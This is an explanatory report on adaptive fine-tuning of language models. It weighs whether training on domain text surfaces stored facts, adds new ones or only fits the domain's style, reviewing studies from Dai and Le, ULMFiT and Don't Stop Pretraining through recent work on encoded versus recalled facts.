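# Adaptive fine-tuning of language models: does training on domain text expose stored knowledge or add new knowledge?

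## What is adaptive fine-tuning, and what is in dispute?

In adaptive fine-tuning, developers take a language model already trained on a large, general collection of text and train it further, with the same objective, on unlabelled text from a narrower domain or a single task, such as medical papers or product manuals. Recent papers mostly call this continued or continual pretraining. The adapted model often does better in its domain than the original, and researchers disagree about why. The extra training may help the model use knowledge it already had, add new knowledge, or only fit the model to the way people in the domain write.

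### Pretraining, weights and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights hold everything the model retains from training, and the model has no separate store of documents.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as a loop. The weights start random. The model takes in a stretch of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function measures how much probability the model gave to the actual next token. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and the training software adjusts all the weights slightly to make the true text more probable. After enough rounds, the result is a base model, meaning a pretrained model not yet adapted to a domain. Nobody has to label the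 text, because it already contains the right answers. In a variant used for BERT and some other models of the late 2010s, the model fills in words hidden within a passage.

*The State of Transfer Learning in NLP* (Ruder, 2019) gives the usual explanation for why a model trained to predict words stores facts in its weights: prediction is hard even for people, and a model cannot do it well without learning syntax, semantics and certain facts about the world. A model that puts high probability on "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" has, in some sense, stored the fact.

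The quantity that the loop drives down is the language-modelling loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative logarithm. Do the same for the other tokens and average the results. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

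Loss is measured in bits with logarithms to base 2 and in nats with natural logarithms. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats. At one half, it would be 1 bit. A lower loss is better. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent measures. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on OpenAI's internal source code. Taken as nats, that is a typical probability of about 37 per cent on the correct token.

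Loss is an average that gives every token equal weight, including punctuation, so it can be low even on text whose facts are new to the model. Greene ran models from the Qwen3 family on news articles published a year after the models' weights were released. The smallest, with 600 million weights, needed 0.80 bits per byte of text and a 14-billion-weight model needed 0.60, while the standard compression program zstd needed 2.47. The models could not have stored those stories, but they predicted them well from general regularities of English, news prose and the world. A fall in loss on a domain after adaptation therefore does not by itself show that the model has gained any particular fact.

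Adaptive fine-tuning repeats the pretraining loop on new text, starting from the base model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains on inputs paired with desired outputs, such as a question with its answer, or a hospital note with the diagnosis code a clerk assigned to it. Developers often do one and then the other. Makers of chat models add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits that stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. In each case, developers can update all the weights or save money with a method such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

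### Ruder's account of the method

Pretrained models perform poorly on text very unlike their training data. Ruder (2021), in *Recent Advances in Language Model Fine-tuning*, presents adaptive fine-tuning as a way to prepare them for such text before any training on the task itself. Ruder follows Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* in defining a domain as a feature space 𝒳, the set of possible inputs, and a probability distribution P(X) over those inputs. In Pan and Yang's example of document classification, two sets of documents in different languages have different feature spaces because the terms differ. Two sets in the same language but on different topics share a feature space but differ in P(X), because the same terms appear with different frequencies and alongside different words.

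According to Ruder, adaptive fine-tuning allows a model to learn about both the feature space 𝒳 and the probability distribution P(X) over it from unlabelled text. A present-day language model mostly needs to learn P(X). It can usually already process any string of tokens from its vocabulary, including hospital shorthand, but it assigns the shorthand too little probability.

The method has three variants, which differ in where the text comes from:

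- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) uses a large corpus from the domain. Ruder traces its benefits to work by Dai and Le in 2015 and to ULMFiT, a 2018 method by Howard and Ruder.
- Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) uses only the text of the task's own training examples and ignores their labels. This can help even though supervised fine-tuning will go over the same examples later, since a label gives one small piece of information about a whole document and next-word prediction gives some at every token. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2020 that TAPT and DAPT complement each other.
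- Language-adaptive fine-tuning uses text in a new language.

Ruder contrasts all of these with behavioural fine-tuning. He defines a task as a label space Y, a prior distribution P(Y) and a conditional distribution P(Y | X), which links inputs to correct outputs. Behavioural fine-tuning aims to teach the model that link by training it on related tasks, such as answering questions or recognising paraphrases, whereas adaptive fine-tuning teaches nothing about it directly. Ruder acknowledges that the distinction is less clear when the task itself is framed as text prediction. This matters more now than it did in 2021, because a chat model processes a question and its answer as one continuous text.

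Ruder writes that an adapted model fits one distribution well "at the expense of its ability to be a general model of language", so a developer serving many domains needs many adaptations. In severe cases, later training causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) names this as the main risk of continual pretraining. The standard remedy is to mix some of the original kind of data into the new corpus. Another survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), describes a recipe of this sort that kept the damage close to negligible in models of 405 million and 10 billion weights.

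A model can also forget abilities without this showing in its loss curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pre-training for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe adapted models to new languages with and without some English in the training mixture. Leaving out English did not affect validation perplexity, but it caused early forgetting of in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt) and held back the models' abilities in the new language.

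The scale of the method has changed too. The 8-billion-parameter version of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a fully open model, went through continued pretraining on roughly 4 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. That is closer to a second pretraining than to a small adjustment, so findings from a small corpus of task text may not apply to it.

Ruder describes adaptive fine-tuning as learning about a target distribution and doesn't claim that it uncovers facts already stored in the weights. His post does mention "pre-trained knowledge", but in a passage on a different technique, text-to-text fine-tuning. The formalism doesn't favour either explanation. If a model comes to put more probability on a true sentence about a drug, its estimate of P(X) changes in the same way whether the fact was new to the weights or already stored there.

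The idea of uncovering stored knowledge also comes from a separate body of writing on post-training, the supervised and reinforcement stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Raschka holds that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that eliciting behaviour from a model is far more efficient than teaching it, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviours latent in the pretraining data. This view does not automatically apply to adaptive fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning supplies rewards and few new documents, while adaptive fine-tuning supplies large collections of documents that may contain many facts the base model never saw. Datology AI, a company that works on training data, observes that practitioners with private data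 tend to assume the opposite and treat fine-tuning as the natural way to add missing domain knowledge.

### Three explanations and what they predict

In an invented example, a hospital adapts a base model to two million of its clinical notes. The model's loss falls on notes it wasn't trained on, and the doctors like its answers better. One doctor asks about the side effects of tarvolin, an uncommon drug that in rare cases causes temporary hearing loss. The question is closed-book, meaning the model must answer from its weights with no documents supplied. Before adaptation, the model listed only nausea and headache.

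On the first explanation, surfacing, the base model already held the fact. Its pretraining text included a case report on tarvolin and hearing loss, and when prompted with the opening of that report, it could complete the crucial sentence. The side effect is therefore an encoded fact, meaning one the model can reproduce in at least one context that strongly prompts it. The base model lacked recall, the ability to state an encoded fact in reply to ordinary questions, however they are phrased. Training on clinical notes supplied the recall, and could have done so even if the notes never mentioned hearing loss. Many papers call this process elicitation.

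Adding knowledge, which some papers call teaching or knowledge injection, means that training stores a fact the weights did not hold before. For example, several of the notes record patients who took tarvolin and lost some hearing, and training stored the connection between the drug and hearing loss in the weights.

If domain fit is the whole explanation, the adapted model is better at predicting the domain's vocabulary, style and format, but it can state only the same facts as before. It predicts "pt c/o SOB" where the base model predicted "the patient complains of shortness of breath". Its replies read like a clinician's, but the doctor still hears about nausea and headache.

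The predictions depend on where a fact appeared. A held-out fact is one that researchers test but that does not appear in the adaptation text.

| Explanation | Facts in both corpora | Facts only in the adaptation text | Held-out facts seen only in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfacing | Recall improves if the base model had encoded them | No gain | Recall improves if the base model had encoded them |
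| Adding | Improvement where pretraining had failed to store them | Improvement | No gain |
| Domain fit | No gain, though loss falls | No gain, though loss falls | No gain |

Recall of facts that appear in both corpora improves under both surfacing and adding, so that improvement does not distinguish between them. Suppose the case report and the notes both mention the hearing loss, and the adapted model now states it. Training on the notes may have made accessible a fact the weights already stored. Or the base model may have trained on the case report once among trillions of tokens and stored nothing from it, in which case the notes added the fact. The evidence that distinguishes surfacing from adding is in the other two columns.

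Filling those columns is hard because it requires knowing what the base model was trained on. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen models to German medicine. They could not rule out that their test questions overlapped with the pretraining data, which Qwen's developers have not disclosed. A model might also answer a question about a held-out fact correctly without having stored the fact. If the notes show that several of tarvolin's chemical relatives damage hearing, for example, the model might guess that tarvolin does too.

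Domain fit probably explains most of the fall in loss. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained three models on up to a million abstracts from PubMed, the biomedical database. They also had ChatGPT rewrite sample abstracts so that only the topic, only the style or only the facts changed, and compared each model's loss on the originals and the rewrites. Adaptation to biomedical topics and academic style accounted for most of the improvement. Factual learning grew steadily with more data but made up only a small portion. That small portion could still reflect many facts, since a fact may depend on one or two tokens in a long abstract. Learning a new fact and surfacing a stored one would also look the same in this comparison, because both would make the true version more probable than the false one.

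A single training run may have more than one explanation. In the German study, Doll and colleagues tracked each model across 18 checkpoints. Another model's preference for the adapted answers reached 90 per cent of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions reached that point after 3.5 billion. Scores for clarity and engagement levelled off early, while scores for factuality kept rising. With only six models in the direct comparison, the difference in timing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the team calls it a tendency. Still, we would expect this pattern if domain fit improved first and factual accuracy later, whether the factual gains came from stored or new knowledge.

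The same hospital model could surface one side effect from an old case report, add another from the notes and forget a third. The boundary between surfacing and domain fit is less clear than it looks in the table. For example, a model that has learned the doctors' abbreviations may state an old fact simply because it can now parse the question. An unchanged average score on held-out facts could mean that the model surfaced nothing, or that it surfaced ten facts and forgot ten others.

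## What did the founding studies show?

Three studies published between 2015 and 2020 established adaptive fine-tuning. All three evaluated it on classification tasks, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones or sorting news stories by topic. They showed that training on unlabelled text from a task or its domain usually improves performance on these tasks. The reason is harder to work out from their results, because none of the researchers tested whether their models could state facts.

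### Pretraining on film reviews

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, studied long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of it. Few researchers then used LSTMs to classify documents, because the networks were hard to train. When Dai and Le trained one directly on labelled reviews from the film site IMDb, it misclassified 13.5 per cent of the test reviews, and training failed if they made the network larger.

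They then put a stage without labels in front. In one version the network learned to predict the next word. In the other, which they called a sequence autoencoder, it read a whole review into a single vector and tried to reproduce the review from that vector. The weights from this stage became the starting point for supervised training. Error on IMDb fell to 7.64 per cent with next-word prediction and 7.24 per cent with the autoencoder, slightly better than the best earlier result of 7.42. (The 7.64 comes from their results table; their text puts it at 8.98.)

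The same method did not help on 10,662 much shorter reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Pretraining on that small collection left the error at 20.3 per cent with the autoencoder and raised it to 21.7 per cent with next-word prediction. Adding similar text reduced the autoencoder's error, to 18.6 per cent with unlabelled IMDb reviews and 16.7 per cent with 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. When Dai and Le gave the network only word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words) learned from the Amazon reviews, the error was 23.3 per cent, so the improvement depended on the network also learning something about how words combine.

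Surfacing cannot explain these results, because the networks started from random weights, with no earlier pretraining. Whatever they gained came from the reviews, but it was not necessarily facts about films. Dai and Le ran the same kind of experiment on small photographs, which the network read one row of pixels at a time. Learning to predict the next row cut a two-layer network's classification error from 26.0 to 18.0 per cent. Dai and Le attributed much of the benefit of pretraining to stability, meaning that supervised training goes better from some starting weights than from others. Stability is a fourth possible reason for a higher score, and it involves neither stored knowledge nor the habits of a domain.

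### ULMFiT puts a general model first

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, objected that Dai and Le's approach needed millions of documents from the domain to work well. Their method, ULMFiT, begins with a general model and adapts it, which makes it adaptive fine-tuning in the present sense. It has three stages:

1. An LSTM with three layers learns next-word prediction on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
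2. The same model continues next-word prediction on the text of the target task, without the labels. Researchers would now call this TAPT.
3. Two new layers go on top of the model to output a label, and the whole model trains on the labelled examples.

Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had mostly produced disappointing results. Howard and Ruder blamed the training procedure, which let the model overfit small datasets and forget what it had learned in pretraining. They introduced three techniques to prevent this.

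Discriminative fine-tuning gives each layer its own learning rate, the number that controls how far the weights move at each update. For layer l, with weights θˡ, learning rate ηˡ and loss J,

θˡ ← θˡ − ηˡ ∇J(θˡ), where ηˡ⁻¹ = ηˡ / 2.6

If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.004, the layer below gets about 0.0015 and the one below that about 0.0006. This follows the reasoning in computer vision that lower layers hold more general features and should change less.

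Slanted triangular learning rates vary the rate over time as well. The rate rises linearly from one thirty-second of its peak to the peak over the first tenth of training, then falls linearly over the rest. Howard and Ruder wanted the model to move quickly to a suitable region of weights and then refine the weights there.

Both of these apply in the second and third stages, while gradual unfreezing applies only in the third. Training starts with only the model's last layer and adds the next layer down after each pass through the data, until every layer is training. When Howard and Ruder instead updated all the layers at once on IMDb, the classifier's error was lowest after the first pass and then rose.

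ULMFiT had an error of 4.6 per cent on the IMDb test set, compared with 5.9 per cent for the best earlier method. On AG, a collection of news stories sorted into four topics, its error was 5.01 per cent, compared with 6.57 per cent. Howard and Ruder then removed the training stages one at a time and measured the error on validation data to find out what each stage contributed. The third dataset here, TREC-6, contains about 5,500 short factual questions sorted by type.

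| Validation error, % | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ULMFiT | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |
| No adaptation to the task's text | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| No pretraining on Wikipedia | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |

Adaptation to the task's text reduced the error from 6.99% to 5.00% on IMDb, from 6.38% to 5.69% on TREC-6 and from 6.09% to 5.38% on AG. The TREC-6 improvement is weak evidence, since it amounts to about four of the roughly 550 validation questions. The improvement also depended on the new techniques. With one learning rate for all layers and no schedule, adaptation raised the TREC-6 error slightly, to 6.54%.

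The bottom two rows are more informative about the cause. On IMDb, a model trained on the reviews but not on Wikipedia had a lower error (5.63) than one trained on Wikipedia without the adaptation stage (6.99). The same holds on AG. If adaptation worked mainly by exposing knowledge stored from Wikipedia, removing Wikipedia should have removed most of the benefit, but on these two datasets it removed little. On TREC-6, error nearly doubled without Wikipedia, perhaps because 5,500 short questions are too little text to learn English from. A question classifier may also benefit from stored facts, such as whether a name belongs to a city or a person. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

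Unlabelled text helped most when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled IMDb reviews and no other IMDb text, ULMFiT matched a model trained from scratch on 10 times as many labelled reviews. When its second stage could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on about 100 times as many. On AG, the multiples were 20 without the extra unlabelled text and 50 with it.

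Howard and Ruder wrote that the second stage converges quickly because the model "only needs to adapt to the idiosyncrasies of the target data", which is close to what domain fit means. They used this explanation to justify the design, but did not examine what the model had learned. They left to future work the questions of what knowledge a pretrained model captures and how fine-tuning changes it.

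### RoBERTa in four domains

ULMFiT's general model was trained only on Wikipedia. By 2020, base models were trained on far more varied text, and it was unclear whether they still needed adapting. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested this on RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and had been trained on 160 gigabytes of books, encyclopedia articles, news and web pages. The paper introduced the names DAPT and TAPT.

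"Don't Stop Pretraining" tested domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) by training four copies of RoBERTa, each for one pass through the text of a different domain. It measured loss on documents left out of the training text, both before and after training.

| Domain | Corpus | Tokens | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 2.68 million papers | 7.55 billion | 1.32 | 0.99 |
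| Computer science | 2.22 million papers | 8.10 billion | 1.63 | 1.34 |
| News | 11.90 million articles | 6.66 billion | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Reviews | 24.75 million Amazon reviews | 2.11 billion | 2.10 | 1.93 |

If the loss is measured in nats, the fall in loss on biomedical text means that the typical probability the model gave to a hidden word rose from about 27 to 37 per cent. On text resembling RoBERTa's original training data, however, the loss rose from 1.19 to 1.63 after adaptation to biomedicine and to 2.07 after adaptation to reviews.

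TAPT consisted of 100 passes through the training text of a single task, with a different 15 per cent of the words hidden each time. Every model, adapted or not, then underwent supervised fine-tuning on the task's labels. Each domain had two tasks. ChemProt involves identifying how a chemical and a protein in a passage are related, and RCT involves identifying what role a sentence plays in the abstract of a medical trial. ACL-ARC involves identifying why one paper cites another, and SciERC how two scientific terms are related. HyperPartisan involves judging whether a news article is extremely partisan, and AG News is the topic task from the ULMFiT study. Helpfulness involves judging whether a product review is useful, and IMDb whether a film review is favourable.

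The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that drops when a classifier misses members of a category or wrongly includes others. Each is an average over five runs.

| Task | Test items | No adaptation | Irrelevant domain | DAPT | TAPT | DAPT, then TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 3,469 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| RCT | 30,135 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ACL-ARC | 139 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
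| SciERC | 974 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| HyperPartisan | 65 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness | 25,000 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

The "irrelevant domain" column is a control for the possibility that any further training would help, whatever the text. Gururangan and colleagues tested the model adapted to reviews on the biomedical tasks, the news model on the computer science tasks, the computer science model on the news tasks and the biomedical model on the review tasks. The content of the text clearly matters, since five scores fell below the unadapted model's, one stayed level, and only the two computer science tasks improved.

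"Don't Stop Pretraining" also tested running TAPT on the text of one task and then fine-tuning for the other task in the same domain. Scores were lower than with TAPT on the task's own text. ACL-ARC dropped from 67.4 to 64.1, RCT from 87.7 to 87.1, and SciERC from 79.3 to 79.1. ChemProt dropped from 82.6 to 80.4, below the 81.9 of a model with no adaptation. ChemProt and RCT both draw on medical research abstracts, so if training on such abstracts generally made stored biomedical knowledge easier to use, we would expect ChemProt to gain something from the RCT text.

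Because relevance mattered so much, the researchers looked for a way to find more relevant text that took little computation. With a small model that represents a sentence by its words, ignoring their order, they placed the task's sentences and a million domain sentences in one vector space. For each task sentence they picked the 50, 150 or 500 nearest neighbours and added them to the TAPT text. On ACL-ARC the score rose with the number of neighbours, from 70.7 to 73.3 to 75.5, which equals the score for DAPT on 2.22 million full papers. On a version of RCT cut down to 500 labelled examples, it rose from 80.8 to 81.2 to 81.7, against 79.8 for TAPT alone and 82.5 for DAPT. ChemProt stayed at about 83.3 however many neighbours they added. Randomly chosen domain sentences generally did worse than near neighbours, though on RCT and ACL-ARC the difference was within the variation between runs.

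The same cut-down RCT task produced the paper's most lopsided comparison in amount of text. Adapting to the remaining 27 megabytes of RCT text, with its labels removed, gave a score of 83.4, while adapting to 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers gave 82.5.

### How the three explanations fare

The largest gain in the study, from 63.0 to 75.4 on ACL-ARC, may not reflect new knowledge of computer science. The task is to judge why one paper cites another, which mostly requires recognising phrases such as "we follow the approach of" or "unlike earlier work". A model that becomes familiar with how computer scientists write should improve at this even if it learns none of the field's results. Otherwise, the gain looks like the best case for added knowledge, because RoBERTa had seen few computer science papers and DAPT supplied over two million.

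The size of the jump is also doubtful. The ACL-ARC test set has 139 items in six categories, and the score gives each category equal weight, so a few items in a rare category can change it a lot. On the development set, a separate sample that researchers use while building a model, DAPT raised the ACL-ARC score only from 71.3 to 73.2. TAPT with randomly chosen extra sentences reached 78.7 on the same set. SciERC is better evidence that DAPT helps, because its score rose on both the test set (from 77.3 to 80.8) and the development set (from 83.8 to 88.4). ChemProt also improved on both.

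News was already part of RoBERTa's training data, yet TAPT raised its AG News score from 93.9 to 94.5. The gain is small but believable, since it was measured on 7,600 stories and scores varied very little between runs. The simpler explanation is that TAPT fitted the model to patterns in this dataset that a broad sample of news does not share. TAPT could also have made usable the knowledge RoBERTa already had, but it would then be odd that DAPT on 11.9 million news articles did nothing for the same task.

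The news results are consistent with domain fit because they show no reliable improvement in task scores. DAPT made the model slightly worse at predicting news, raising its loss from 1.08 to 1.16, while the HyperPartisan score rose from 86.6 to 88.2. If that gain were real, something other than better prediction must have caused it. But HyperPartisan's test set has 65 articles, so 1.6 points is about one article. The scores also varied widely between runs, and Gururangan and colleagues discarded and replaced runs in which training had plainly failed. On the development set, DAPT lowered the HyperPartisan score from 84.0 to 79.1. The score on the other news task did not change.

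They did not say why the news loss rose. One guess is that RoBERTa already predicted news about as well as it could, and that restarting training at a fairly high learning rate disturbed the weights slightly more than one pass over the data could correct.

Their own conclusion suggests that adaptation adds knowledge. They wrote that even RoBERTa, which was large for its time, "struggles to encode the complexity of a single textual domain". If the weights lack something about the domain, adaptation has to add it. The rising loss on other text is consistent with this, since a model short of capacity would have to overwrite old material to store new. But they tested only one size of model, so the results can't show that size was the problem. RoBERTa may have predicted scientific papers badly because it was trained on few of them, as none of its five sources was a collection of such papers. RoBERTa-base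 is also small by present standards, with less than a hundredth of the weights of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model that Greene tested. And the "complexity" of a domain includes its vocabulary and conventions as well as its facts. The RCT comparison suggests that conventions accounted for much of the improvement on that task. The 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers must contain far more facts than the 27 megabytes of trial abstracts, but the abstracts are written exactly like the ones in the test.

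A later experiment removed the domain training altogether. Sachidananda, Kessler and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Domain Adaptation of Language Models via Adaptive Tokenization*, changed only how RoBERTa splits words into tokens. RoBERTa's tokeniser breaks "oboe" into "ob" and "oe", because the word is rare in general text. In a corpus about classical music, "oe" would follow "ob" much more often. For a sequence of tokens s, they calculated P(s), the share of cases in which the sequence without its last token goes on to become s. They did this in the domain corpus D and in an approximation of RoBERTa's original corpus S, and scored each sequence by

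R(s) = P_D(s) log [P_D(s) / P_S(s)]

The 10,000 highest-scoring sequences became new tokens. In the simpler of two versions, each new token's vector started as the average of its pieces' vectors. Supervised fine-tuning followed, with no further language-model training in between.

In this version, the model received only a list of 10,000 character strings from the domain corpus, which is very unlikely to have taught it how a protein behaves. Sachidananda and colleagues nevertheless reported that it achieved 97 per cent of DAPT's total gain across six of the eight tasks, using the DAPT scores from the 2020 paper. If domain vocabulary alone can do that, new knowledge accounts for very little of DAPT's gain.

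The 97 per cent figure is not very reliable because it depends heavily on HyperPartisan, which has only 65 test articles. The gains on the six tasks add up to 20.1 points for the new tokens and 20.6 for DAPT, but 6.5 of those 20.1 points come from HyperPartisan. Without it, the share drops to about 72 per cent. On ACL-ARC the new tokens reached 70.1, against 75.4 for DAPT, and on SciERC they did slightly better than DAPT. So a large part of DAPT's benefit in these tasks probably comes from handling the domain's words better. Some of the rest could be new knowledge, but it could equally be phrasing and style, which a list of tokens doesn't cover.

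Ladkat, Miyajiwala and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Simple and Efficient Task-Adaptive Pre-training for Text Classification*, reached a similar view of TAPT. They adapted BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, while freezing everything except the embedding layer, which holds one vector for each token. On IMDb, accuracy was 92.6 without adaptation, 93.02 when they adapted only the embedding layer, and 93.19 when they adapted the whole model. The two kinds of TAPT also performed nearly equally on three other datasets. These results are weak support for domain fit, because adapting the whole model barely helped, and it lowered accuracy on one dataset, of emotions in tweets.

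### Why classification scores cannot show which facts a model held

In most of these tasks, the answer is in the passage given to the model. Suppose a test sentence reports that two patients lost some hearing after taking tarvolin, the invented drug from the hospital example, and the model must label the relation between the drug and the symptom. A model that has never encountered tarvolin can choose "side effect" from the wording alone, so the task can't distinguish it from a model that learned about the hearing loss in pretraining. Closed-book questions can distinguish the two because they don't supply the passage.

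Supervised fine-tuning between adaptation and the test adds another difficulty. It changes the weights again and replaces the layer that predicted words with one that can only choose among the task's labels. The test therefore scores a third model, distinct from the base and adapted models. If that model does well on ChemProt, it may have benefited from facts in its pretraining data, facts in the DAPT corpus, the 4,169 labelled examples or, as in Dai and Le's photograph experiment, starting weights that made the labelled examples easier to learn from.

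*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) showed that classification can improve greatly even when the model has no earlier knowledge. The study used a design similar to Dai and Le's, with newer models. The researchers took a small version of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, and set its 14 million weights to random values. They pretrained it only on the text of one classification dataset, then fine-tuned it on the same dataset's labels. Across ten datasets, the average gain over a model with no pretraining was 103.7 per cent of the gain from standard pretraining on 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. On AG News, which has 27 megabytes of text, the model trained this way scored 94.34 per cent and the standard one 93.72. Applying TAPT to the standard model raised its score to 94.07, still slightly below the model that had no general knowledge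 to surface.

The gains seem more likely to have come from learning regularities common to the whole dataset than from memorising particular texts. Krishna and colleagues split datasets in half, pretrained models on one half, and fine-tuned them on either the same half or the other. Using the same half twice had no consistent advantage. It should have helped if the models had mainly benefited from specific facts in the examples.

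General pretraining contributed more in some other tasks. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, pretraining on the task's own text produced 77 per cent of the gain from standard pretraining. For answering questions about a supplied passage, commonsense inference and finding names in text, it produced roughly 40 to 80 per cent. Some of the shortfall may be knowledge of the world that small datasets don't contain, and some may be competence in English, but a single score for the finished model can't separate the two.

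A classification score can also miss knowledge that a model has gained. DAPT on biomedical papers could add thousands of drug side effects to RoBERTa's stored knowledge without raising its RCT score, because that knowledge does not help classify a sentence as describing a trial's methods or its results.

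## How can we tell that a model holds a fact it does not state?

Surfacing is possible only if a model's weights hold facts that the model fails to state when asked. A wrong answer alone does not show that the weights hold the fact. In the hospital example, the base model left hearing loss off its list of tarvolin's side effects, and it could have done so whether or not its weights had stored the case report. Researchers therefore need another way to test for the fact. They have recreated the passage in which it appeared, read the model's internal activity, and supplied the first piece of the answer.

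### Encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but fail to reach it from this question. They compare the first case to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key.

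Their method tests each fact in two settings. The first resembles pretraining: the model receives the Wikipedia passage that states the fact, cut off just before the answer, and completes the sentence. Chat models do not always continue a text as expected, so an alternative version keeps the passage but replaces its last sentence with a question. The second setting is closed-book, with four questions asked without the passage. Two are direct, asking for the item that comes later in the passage (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two are reversed, asking for the earlier item (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?). Each direction has one question worded close to Wikipedia and one in everyday language.

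The model answers every question eight times and a second model grades the answers. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is g(q) = c / (c + i). For a fact with a set E of passage-based tests and a set Q of closed-book questions,

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E

known: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q

A fact counts as encoded after one success with the passage, but as known only after success on all four closed-book questions.

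Many models can write out intermediate text before they answer, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking. The researchers switch thinking off for the passage-based tests, since a model could otherwise work out an answer it had never stored. They ask the closed-book questions with and without thinking. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for four of the models.

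| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 10.4% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 56.7% |
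| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The 2,150 facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the facts and wrote the questions, and a check against Google Search removed questions with more than one right answer. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million responses, including answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. On a sample of 4,160 responses, a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with their main grader 98.2 per cent of the time.

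GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them (the range in the results section; the introduction has 25 to 33). Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded falls from 85 per cent at 1 billion weights to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recallable without thinking rises from about 14 to 40 per cent.

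The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing any single test, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. It would count as encoding 99 per cent of the facts, which requires passing only one of two tests, but as knowing only 66 per cent, which requires passing all four. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. But a model may well state an "unknown" fact in reply to some questions. The larger models fail only the reversed questions for 40 to 50 per cent of their unknown facts. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 gives the right answer for 82.9 per cent of the facts it encodes, leaving about 17 per cent that it encodes but does not answer correctly.

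### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encodes, it recalls 84.6 per cent in the popular group and 63.3 per cent in the rare group. Most of its errors on rare facts are therefore failures of recall, whereas earlier researchers mostly attributed such errors to limited capacity. This is encouraging for surfacing, since the facts specialists ask about are often rare.

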